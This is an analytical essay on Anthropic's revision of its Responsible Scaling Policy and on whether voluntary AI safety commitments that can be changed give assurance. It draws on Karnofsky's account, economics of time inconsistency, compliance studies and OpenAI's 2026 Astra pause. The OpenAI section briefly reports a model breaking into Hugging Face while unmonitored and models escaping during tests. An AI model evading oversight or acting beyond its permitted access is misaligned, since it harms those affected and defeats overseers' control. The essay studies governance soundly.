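Karnofsky's most serious criticism of the old policy is that it distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Under the RSP, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to slow down or pause alone, a great sacrifice that he thinks would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but Williams and Freund note that such an incentive could mislead outsiders about the risk.

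Version 3.0 reduced the pressure by removing most of the consequences that depended on the answer. Anthropic could instead have kept those consequences and given the judgement to someone with less to lose. A restaurant owner who must close if his kitchen fails a hygiene inspection is a poor judge of his own kitchen, so cities send an inspector and keep the rule about closing.

Karnofsky wants outside review but thought it was too early to depend on it. A reviewer could publicly judge secret material, and Anthropic would find it hard to respond without revealing it. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to them, and government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. He still accepts that Anthropic should ideally require outside review at a lower threshold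 than version 3.0 does, and says the threshold is where it is partly because there wasn't time to refine it.

Events since then have weakened the case for waiting. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February *Risk Report* on automated research, using non-public material from Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion and found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis. Karnofsky's critics would want much this kind of outside scrutiny, but it still depends heavily on Anthropic's willingness to take part. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now call for such a review, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

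Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once finding high risk no longer meant it might have to stop work. METR judged the February report, the first under the new policy, still more reassuring than its evidence allowed. But that report is a poor test of the prediction, because it came out with the policy and staff must have prepared much of it under the old one. Later events fit the prediction better. In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In November, by Zinner's account, it declared that the AI-research threshold had been met, which no longer obliged it to pause. But its models had improved in the meantime and it had reworded the threshold, so nobody can say how much dropping the obligation to pause contributed.

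An outside assessor with no stake in the answer would be under much less of the pressure that Karnofsky describes, but would still face the same ambiguity. METR had to rely on Anthropic's figures when it put the pace of AI progress just below the threshold, and a different reading of the same data could have put it above. Karnofsky's testimony supports the claim that a company is biased when it applies a burdensome rule to itself, and that is at least as good a reason to change who applies the rule as to drop it.

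### Repairing a rule and removing it

The fourth premise is that faults in a requirement justify correcting it. Critics such as aysja objected that Anthropic had removed the if-then structure instead of adjusting it. Karnofsky replied that the structure itself was the mistake.

Anthropic used the old table of thresholds and safeguards to tell the world what would make AI safe, to assess risk in public, and to set priorities for its staff. Karnofsky argues that a target chosen because it would keep risk low worldwide can be useless as a plan for one company. Version 3.0 therefore separates the industry recommendations from the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. He does not think Anthropic could have published the Roadmap and kept the old commitments, because staff would have had two conflicting sets of priorities. He grants that the Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy, but he would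 not have wanted to write them while an unwelcome finding could force a pause.

This is a good explanation of why Anthropic split the policy up, but not of why the part that binds Anthropic contains no general promise to stop. A company can plan its work around achievable goals and still name a level of danger at which it will not continue, just as a construction firm can have both a building schedule and a rule about stopping in high winds. Karnofsky leaves the promise out because he thinks that pausing alone would probably do no good, and that he could not reliably specify when it would. Those reasons are separate from the living-document argument, which on its own supports repairing the old commitment more than removing it.

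The argument for living documents supports some loosenings. When a requirement fails at its purpose, as the three-month interval did, keeping it for the sake of consistency makes nobody safer. But the argument doesn't give the developer special authority to decide that a requirement has failed. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's willingness to keep revising, but they also observe that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

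### Planned adaptation

Public regulators have dealt with ageing rules for much longer. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys American environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes designed to keep up with new knowledge. The paper's principle is that old rules should be consistent with what experts know today as well as with what they knew when the rules were written. Under planned adaptation, a regulator commits in advance to re-examining a rule and arranges to collect the evidence needed for that review. It can also say beforehand which findings would lead it to change the rule.

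*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) gives drug licensing as an example. Under adaptive licensing, the regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. It then uses patient registries and electronic health records to assess how safe and effective the drug has been, and adjusts the licence. The Clean Air Act similarly requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

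Regulators need fixed reviews because they tend to leave old rules alone. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, attributes this to incentives that favour inaction, pressure from regulated firms and competing priorities. An AI developer with its own safety framework is both the regulator and the regulated firm, so it has a strong motive to revisit rules that cost it money and a weaker one to revisit rules that are too lax. A fixed review is therefore useful mainly because it makes the developer look for both rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax.

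METR's post suggests how this could work for biology. Companies could pool funds for laboratory trials, or government institutes could run them, perhaps twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and its author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Companies would decide beforehand which results should trigger stronger safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered one possible result in advance. They said they would associate a fivefold benefit from using models in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's estimates.

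The RSP had some of this from the start. Williams and Freund list regular updates among its original commitments, and its escape clause included a condition for lowering safeguards. But Anthropic did not rely on that clause in February 2026. Most of the reasons it gave were things it had learned since adopting the policy, including that its tests were ambiguous. Suppose Anthropic had written in the 2023 policy that it would reconsider the pause commitment if its tests were still inconclusive a year after a model approached a threshold, and had named an outside body to judge whether they were. Critics could then have checked the February decision against a condition that Anthropic had set before it knew how much it would lose by pausing. Anthropic could not have foreseen every reason for changing the policy, but it could have chosen a review date and an outside reviewer without knowing what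 the tests would show.

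## Whether a commitment that can be changed at will gives assurance

A safety policy can keep improving and still be of little use to the people who rely on it. A legislator deciding whether to regulate, or a researcher choosing an employer, wants to know what a developer will do if its safeguards fall behind its models. They want assurance, meaning justified confidence that the developer will act as it said when doing so is against its interests. Sceptics argue that a policy the developer can change at will does not give them this assurance.

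### The sceptical argument

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Thomas that people want commitments so that they can rely on them "when the environment is not favourable". When a safeguard is easy to maintain, a developer will probably adopt it whether or not it has promised to. The promise starts to matter when keeping it would put the developer at a disadvantage, for example by holding back a model that a competitor is about to match. That is also when the developer most wants to drop it. If the developer can change the text without consequences, it will keep the commitment only when it would have acted that way anyway. Anyone trying to predict its behaviour could then ignore the framework and study its incentives.

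A commitment that can be changed at will has the same defect as an insurance policy that the insurer may cancel once the house is on fire. Such a policy would be worth nothing to the customer, even if the insurer had never cancelled one.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner will prefer to do something else when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. The government learns nothing new in the meantime, so it could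 have predicted its change of mind when it made the announcement.

A safety framework can benefit its developer early, by reassuring recruits and policymakers, and constrain it only later, when a model nears a threshold. By then the developer has already received most of the benefit, so it has less reason to keep the rule. The argument for living documents is about a different kind of change, in which the developer revises a rule because it has learned something. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer is revising a rule for that reason or because the rule has become inconvenient.

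Game theorists call an announcement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody is bound by it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, drivers believe each other's turn signals because they all want to avoid a crash. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the further the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's, the less such a message can convey, until it conveys nothing. Careful and careless developers both benefit if the public thinks they would pause, so a developer's statement that it would pause gives outsiders little evidence of which kind it is.

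Critics of the AI companies think experience supports this. Ruben Bloom, another participant in the debate, sees the RSP as the second reassurance from Anthropic to fail, after the understanding that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Yudkowsky could recall only one person at an AI company who had promised an expensive safety measure and not reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". He named Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, who turned down higher offers in order to sell the company to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky was speaking from memory, and people remember broken promises more readily than kept ones, so a count of the promises companies have kept and broken would be better evidence.

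### What it costs to revise

Changing a commitment is never quite as easy as the sceptical argument assumes. Asked what a commitment is worth if its author can revise it at any time, Karnofsky says that version 3.0 took him a year of hard work, which was nothing like that. Thomas says that Anthropic's staff could see early discussion of such a rewrite from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before it came out. Leaders who wanted to drop a safeguard just to save money would have had to do so in front of the people who had built it.

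A commitment's revision cost is everything a developer loses by loosening it, including reputation, staff, regulators' goodwill and internal effort. Karnofsky gives a small-scale example. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it published a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed changing how the classifiers work or exempting a customer from them, colleagues have often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Having to explain a change deters weak proposals more than strong ones, because a good reason is easy to write down.

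I.M.J. McInnis, who commented on Karnofsky's account, was unconvinced. McInnis took Karnofsky to be saying that the commitments had been inconvenient to revise and ought to be more convenient. This is a little unfair, since Karnofsky wants to keep some friction, though less than there was for version 3.0. But even a slow revision can be much less of a burden than keeping the commitment. Version 3.0 took a year of drafting and drew hostile headlines. By Karnofsky's account, though, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and the old policy might then have forced the years-long pause he feared.

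Developers also face unequal penalties for revising their commitments. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken such promises seriously. If the public does behave this way, a developer can avoid the penalty by promising little.

A company may also make its safety framework easier to weaken without amending it. If it breaks up the team whose whole job is the framework, it loses the people who would resist weakening it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety.

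### A model with four requirements

If revising a commitment carries any burden at all, then the developer can't change it freely, but that doesn't settle how large the burden should be. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose complying with a requirement costs the developer *c*, the safeguard is worth *b* to everyone it protects, and loosening the requirement costs the developer *r*. The developer looks only at its own costs, so it loosens the requirement when complying costs more than loosening (*c* > *r*). Loosening is warranted when complying costs more than the safeguard is worth (*c* > *b*). The table shows what the developer does about four requirements at different values of *r*.

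| Requirement | *c* | *b* | Right choice | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 9 | *r* = 2 if warranted, 9 if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and valuable | 3 | 10 | Keep | Loosens (wrong) | Keeps (right) | Keeps (right) | Keeps (right) |
| Costly and valuable | 8 | 10 | Keep | Loosens (wrong) | Loosens (wrong) | Keeps (right) | Keeps (right) |
| Costly, of little value | 8 | 2 | Loosen | Loosens (right) | Loosens (right) | Keeps (wrong) | Loosens (right) |
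| Cheap, of little value | 3 | 1 | Loosen | Loosens (right) | Keeps (wrong) | Keeps (wrong) | Loosens (right) |

If *r* is the same for every loosening, the developer makes the right choice on exactly two of the four requirements, whatever the value of *r*. It loosens all four if *r* is below 3, loosens only the two with *c* = 8 if *r* is at least 3 but below 8, and keeps all four if *r* is 8 or more. Two of the requirements have *c* = 3 and two have *c* = 8, and in each pair one should be kept and the other loosened. A developer that compares only *c* with *r* treats both requirements in a pair the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

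If the developer loses 2 from a warranted loosening and 9 from an unwarranted one, it makes the right decision on all four requirements. It drops the two of little value, since 8 and 3 are both more than 2, and keeps the two valuable ones, since 3 and 8 are both less than 9.

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not. Keeping a requirement produces a net benefit of *b* minus *c*, and dropping it produces none. Before subtracting *r* for each revision, the total net benefit is 0 when *r* is below 3, 5 when it is between 3 and 8, and 1 when it is higher. When *r* depends on whether the loosening is warranted, the total is 9. If *r* has to be uniform, a moderate value is best, but almost half of the benefit the safeguards could produce is lost.

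Outsiders most need assurance about the safeguard that is both burdensome and valuable. Making every revision difficult would protect it, but would also lock the developer into requirements that are not worth keeping, which is what Karnofsky objects to. If every revision is easy, the developer can correct its mistakes, but no safeguard is protected. Assurance without rigidity requires making it harder to loosen a commitment for bad reasons than for good ones. Karnofsky similarly wants it to be hard to weaken a good policy for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. Making every revision easier does not achieve that. In the table, it moves the developer from the column for 5 to the column for 1, unless something else makes it harder to loosen commitments for bad reasons.

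This is harder than the model suggests. Reputation and goodwill depend on outsiders, who see the developer's stated reason but not *b*. If they cannot tell a warranted loosening from an unwarranted one, they will react to both the same way, and the revision cost will be uniform again. So the result depends on whether outsiders have workable tests for this.

They also need some power to act on their judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence that a medical device is safe and withdraw its authorisation if the evidence is poor. No outside body has that power over a developer that amends its own framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design, though this is one analyst's view.

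The model also measures cost and value in the same units, which favors the developer. If a developer loses customers to a rival during a pause, that loss is part of its *c*, but the rival gains much of what the developer loses, so society as a whole may lose little. Loosening the commitment can therefore seem warranted when only the company's own losses are counted, even though it is not.

### Costly exits from monetary rules and trade agreements

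Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) begins with a government that wants people to expect low inflation. Once employers and workers have set wages on that expectation, the government is tempted to create jobs by stimulating the economy, which raises prices. Employers and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages from the start, so the country gets inflation without extra jobs. One remedy is to put monetary policy in the hands of a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker may do too little in a severe recession.

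In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times, the penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker acts freely. After a severe shock, the benefit would outweigh the penalty, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The best penalty is greater than zero but low enough that the government would sometimes accept it.

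Lohmann's cost is the same whatever the government's reason for departing from the rule. It still works well, because a severe shock both makes the government want to depart and makes departing a good idea. This is like having only two of the four requirements, the valuable one that is easy to meet and the one that is hard to meet and has little value. A revision cost of 5 correctly keeps the first in place and allows the second to be dropped.

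Much of the dispute is about whether AI safety is like this. Karnofsky thinks the most expensive requirements, such as securing model weights against states before continuing, would achieve little if only one company met them. If he is right, high cost is a sign of a poor requirement, and ordinary friction will mostly preserve the good requirements and let the bad ones be dropped. Sceptics expect safeguards to matter most when they cost most, because models become both more dangerous and more profitable as they become more capable. If the sceptics are right, the typical requirement is either costly and valuable or cheap and of little value, and with a revision cost of 5 the company would drop the first kind and keep the second.

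Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner study trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that signs such an agreement cannot predict when a domestic industry will demand protection from imports. Without an escape clause, governments may refuse to sign or may break the agreement under pressure, but if they can use a clause without penalty, they will use it constantly and the agreement will do little to restrain them. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that using the clause should carry a penalty, so that a government uses it only when domestic pressure is unusually strong and returns to the agreement afterwards.

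Political pressure is a poor guide to whether protection is justified, and actual trade law makes the penalty for departing from a commitment depend partly on the grounds. To restrict imports under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a government must investigate and find that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury to a domestic industry. If imports have risen in absolute terms and the government has followed the rules, the exporting countries may not retaliate for the first three years. A government without those grounds has no such shield from retaliation. This is close to a penalty of 2 for a warranted departure and 9 for an unwarranted one, and it relies on published criteria and a body that can rule on whether a government has met them.

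### How often companies keep voluntary promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI companies' promises. It covers eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what their models can do. The study breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for an indicator if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what it promised.

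The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic and Google, all scored at least 60 per cent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company had a perfect score. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

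The last result cannot confirm that the sceptics are right, even though security is expensive and the companies seem to have neglected it. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to disclose anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since that would help attackers. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A zero may therefore mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without saying so, or had little to protect.

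A high score is no easier to interpret, because a company may have planned to test its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which anyone would need to know to judge its effect. Their study does show that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises. The commitments came with no monitoring and no penalty for breaking them. If nobody can see a breach, a company can break its commitment with little consequence and without revising the text.

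Climate targets offer a larger sample and clearer outcomes. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves emissions targets ending in 2020. They found that 88 (9 per cent) missed their targets, 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on them, and the remaining 60 per cent or so met them.

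Jiang, Kim and Lu also looked at what happened to the companies after they missed their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices and no significant change in the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. When companies had first announced the targets, news coverage had become more favourable and their environmental ratings had improved. This is what one would expect from time inconsistency, since companies were rewarded for announcing targets and faced little penalty for missing them.

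The study is good evidence that companies can abandon a public target with almost no penalty, even when thousands of investors and activists say they care about it. It is weaker evidence that companies abandon targets whenever they can, because most of these companies met theirs despite facing so little penalty. Some had probably chosen easy targets, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020 whatever they had promised. Frontier developers also get far more attention. Mowshowitz notes that most mainstream coverage of version 3.0 described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. Anthropic's reputation therefore suffered more than those of nearly all the companies that missed their climate targets, although a smaller change to a safety framework might get as little attention as those missed targets did.

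### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI supplied the best evidence on the other side. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

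Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

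OpenAI could have amended the Preparedness Framework under its own procedure before the August announcement. This would not have been surprising, since OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It could also have waited for firmer results, because the framework leaves the decision about a threshold to the company's overall judgement of the evidence. Instead, it acted on a result it described as preliminary. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown, and this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

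The pause is a counterexample to the claim that AI companies always renege when a safety promise becomes expensive, but the framework may not have caused it. One other possible explanation is the Hugging Face break-in in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the break-in, before it had concluded anything about Astra. In August it attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra finding, but *Path to Astra* described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in.

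OpenAI also had reasons of its own to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI and other developers were under growing scrutiny because their models had escaped during tests. The framework lists OpenAI's infrastructure among the things a model at the Critical level might be used to attack. A company with no framework might also have paused if it had just seen one of its models break into another company and then found that the next one was probably better at hacking. If so, someone who knew OpenAI's preferences could have predicted the pause just as well without the commitment.

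The speed of the first announcement is the strongest sign that the framework mattered. Within a day of deciding that Astra might have crossed a named threshold, OpenAI had paused work and told the public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained the slowdown by saying that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. This suggests that he thought people would hold OpenAI to its earlier statements, though it is easy to say afterwards.

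It is also unclear how strict the commitment was. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. In August it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. That can be defended as compliance, since the company had specified new controls and the model's status was still uncertain, but OpenAI was again judging its own compliance.

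The delay was also short, with three weeks between the Astra announcement and the restart of the large training run. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period in a way that is importantly costly. If he had applied the same test to OpenAI, the August pause would probably have been costly enough but too short. The slowdown did continue in some form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company was still pausing internal training and holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

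OpenAI accepted weeks of delay under a policy it could have changed, while Anthropic removed a commitment that it thought might delay it by years. Both decisions would make sense if revising a commitment is worse for a company than weeks of delay but less bad than years of it. A simpler possible explanation is that each company did what it would have done without a framework. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which a developer plainly wanted to go ahead, could have rewritten the rule, and stopped anyway.

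## Infeasible commitments and the principle that ought implies can

Anthropic defends version 3.0 of its RSP by arguing that the old policy was badly designed and that the company may have been unable to comply with it. When it announced the change, it wrote that the safeguards for its most capable future models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". If they are impossible, Anthropic seems to have a complete answer to the charge of backsliding, because people rarely blame someone for not doing the impossible.

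Philosophers call the underlying principle "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. It holds that people are obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though she may have a duty to shout for help. Applied to a safety framework, the defence runs as follows:

1. The developer cannot build the safeguard.
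2. Nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, so the developer is not obliged to build it.
3. It is no fault to drop a requirement that obliges nobody.

The disputed safeguard is the protection of model weights against theft by states. Whether a developer can justify loosening the commitment by saying it cannot build this safeguard depends on what "cannot" means and on whether building it was the only way to comply.

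### Four meanings of "cannot"

A safeguard might be technically impossible, meaning nobody could build it with present knowledge at any price. Anthropic's evidence for this is RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report's security Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, and Anthropic quotes the report's judgement that this is "currently not possible".

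But Williams and Freund point out that the requirement Anthropic dropped was a counterpart to Level 4, and Anthropic quotes nothing from RAND to show that Level 4 is impossible. It mentions Level 5 only to illustrate how hard the problem is. The illustration is relevant, because in version 2.2 Anthropic expected that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically might need more than the Level 4 counterpart. Even so, the impossibility of a standard that Anthropic might have adopted later does not excuse it from meeting the one it had.

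Level 5 also looks more achievable than it did. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built Level 5 facilities, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Nobody has shown that such a facility would work as intended. The design also covers only inference (running a finished model), and a developer must protect the weights during training too.

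A safeguard might instead be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND expected Level 5 to need help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* calls for unprecedented coordination among AI companies, data-centre providers and governments, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort. Some of this work has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard for Level 5, and NIST, the American standards agency, scheduled a workshop on securing AI data centres for July 2026.

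Someone who promises to move a piano and finds it too heavy for one person still has to look for help. If none comes, she is excused until it does. Anthropic says that it hoped to coordinate with governments and that they have moved slowly. That would support suspending the requirement until help arrived. Version 3.0 goes further, because Anthropic will now adopt stronger security only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Neither condition depends much on whether outside help has made the security possible.

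Karnofsky's main argument is that he saw no way to secure the weights against states before Anthropic's models might cross the higher thresholds. Specialists were not much more optimistic. In *Security* (2025), a conference talk, Thiergart described a group of about 40 people aiming to let American AI companies deploy Level 5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, Level 5 will probably come too late for the first models that can automate AI research.

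However, the old policy required the security to be ready when a model crossed the threshold, not by a calendar date. Anthropic could therefore postpone the deadline by training its models more slowly, just as an airline can delay a flight to finish inspecting the plane. Karnofsky allows for this when he says there is no path *except* by pausing or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

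Finally, a safeguard might be possible only if the company gives up something it is unwilling to lose. Karnofsky writes that protection against the best-resourced states seems incompatible, in the near term, with being "a high-velocity AI development company". That means Anthropic could have had the security by giving up the speed. He may be right that the security was not worth the loss of speed, but keeping the speed was still a choice. The company should defend that choice by comparing what it would have lost with what the public would have gained, and "ought implies can" does not help with the comparison.

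### Unable and unwilling

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the political philosopher David Estlund proposes a test for telling inability from unwillingness. People can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside may say he is too selfish to bring himself to stop, but he would succeed if he tried, so his selfishness does not excuse him.

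Anthropic could well keep trying to secure its weights against a state and still fail to do so by a given date. A company can, however, stop a training run, as OpenAI did with some of its own for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic and Karnofsky both treat a pause as an option that Anthropic has. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which he would favour Anthropic pausing alone.

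However, he does not believe that a policy like the RSP will make any frontier developer pause for long. This is a prediction about what companies will be willing to do, and it doesn't show that they are unable to pause, even if it is true of all of them. Estlund imagines people queuing to ask whether their selfishness is a moral failing. The answer for the first person is the same however many others are waiting. Competitors' actions may affect how much good a pause would do, but they don't affect whether a company can pause.

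Estlund's test is harder to apply to an organisation than to a person. A safety officer who argues for a pause and loses has an excuse, because the officer was unable to make the company stop. But the company could still have stopped if its board and executives had decided to, so the officer's inability does not necessarily excuse the company.

Williams and Freund also rely on a prediction about willingness, but they use it to give advice. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the pause commitment and honour it, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

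Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss a similar problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation, he will never get round to writing the review. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline so that the editor can ask someone else. They also hold that he ought to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. Similarly, Williams and Freund may be right that a company that will not pause should admit it. Admitting it prevents people from relying on a false assurance, but it doesn't show that the company was right to be unwilling to pause.

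### Secure the weights or pause

The larger difficulty for the defence is that the old RSP gave Anthropic more than one way to comply. Version 2.2 listed these for ASL-3. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

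Anthropic never wrote equivalent steps for ASL-4, but its general commitment not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards had the same form. The commitment is disjunctive, meaning that Anthropic could satisfy it either by securing the weights or by pausing. If securing the weights is impossible, Anthropic can comply only by pausing, and "ought implies can" cancels the commitment only if pausing is also impossible.

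A theatre owner might promise not to open until he has installed a second fire exit. If the builders then discover that the wall cannot take one, he is excused from installing the exit, but he still has to keep the theatre closed. He made the promise for the case in which the exit was not ready, so it would be odd if he could open because it can never be ready.

One reply is that a pause by Anthropic alone would be futile or even harmful, because less careful developers would carry on. If this is true, it is a good reason not to pause, but Anthropic would then be arguing that it should not keep the commitment, rather than that it could not. That argument requires weighing benefits and harms using evidence about competitors, which would be unnecessary if Anthropic had shown that it was unable to keep the commitment.

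Another, stronger reply is that a company cannot seriously promise a pause it could not survive. During a pause of several years, Anthropic might lose its customers, researchers and investors to competitors, and it is at least strange for a company to promise something that would destroy it. But the old policy allowed Anthropic to keep selling models below the threshold, so its income would have shrunk gradually as competitors improved. Karnofsky says only that declaring a higher threshold crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company", not that the company would have failed.

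A company can also begin a pause that it will not survive, and if it goes bankrupt, it will still not be training models. The danger is that its weights might then pass to a less careful owner, but it could delete them first, as version 2.2 already required for weights that Anthropic could not protect. The survival reply works better as an argument about which promises to make. If Anthropic believed in 2023 that it could not survive a long pause, it had a good reason either not to promise a pause or to state how long a pause it could survive.

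### When the promisor is to blame for the inability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984) challenges the principle itself. In its example, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a film because he wants to see it, knowing that the cinema is too far away to get back in time. If "ought implies can" were true, Adams would no longer be obliged to meet Brown once he had taken his seat, and he could escape any promise by making himself unable to keep it. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the principle is a rule of conversation. People who use "ought" to give advice normally imply that the listener can follow it, since the advice would otherwise be pointless, but people who use it to blame someone often don't imply that the person can do what they ought to do.

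Defenders of the principle, such as Peter Vranas in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007), reply that Adams does lose the obligation when he loses the ability. But he did wrong by making himself unable to keep it, and he now has other duties, such as apologising. Ordinary usage seems closer to Sinnott-Armstrong's view. In an experiment he published with Vladimir Chituc and colleagues in 2016, people more readily said that someone ought to keep an appointment they could no longer keep if the inability was their own fault. For a safety framework, the two views have much the same practical result. If a developer could have met a requirement by starting earlier and knowingly did not, its inability does not show that it did nothing wrong.

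In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it recognised, when it wrote the first policy, that some of the later safeguards would likely be "difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally". It hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them. But in version 2.2 of the policy, in force until that announcement, Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have had ASL-3 mainly in mind, since it had not defined ASL-4, but the table that follows the quoted sentence includes the ASL-4 security standard.

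When Karnofsky was promoting such policies, he already thought that security against states would be unachievable if very powerful AI came soon. He supported including it anyway, to establish that it was desirable, and assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't. This is an honest account of how an unachievable requirement got into a policy, but it doesn't help Anthropic's defence much, because someone who doubts they can keep a promise should disclose the doubt when making it.

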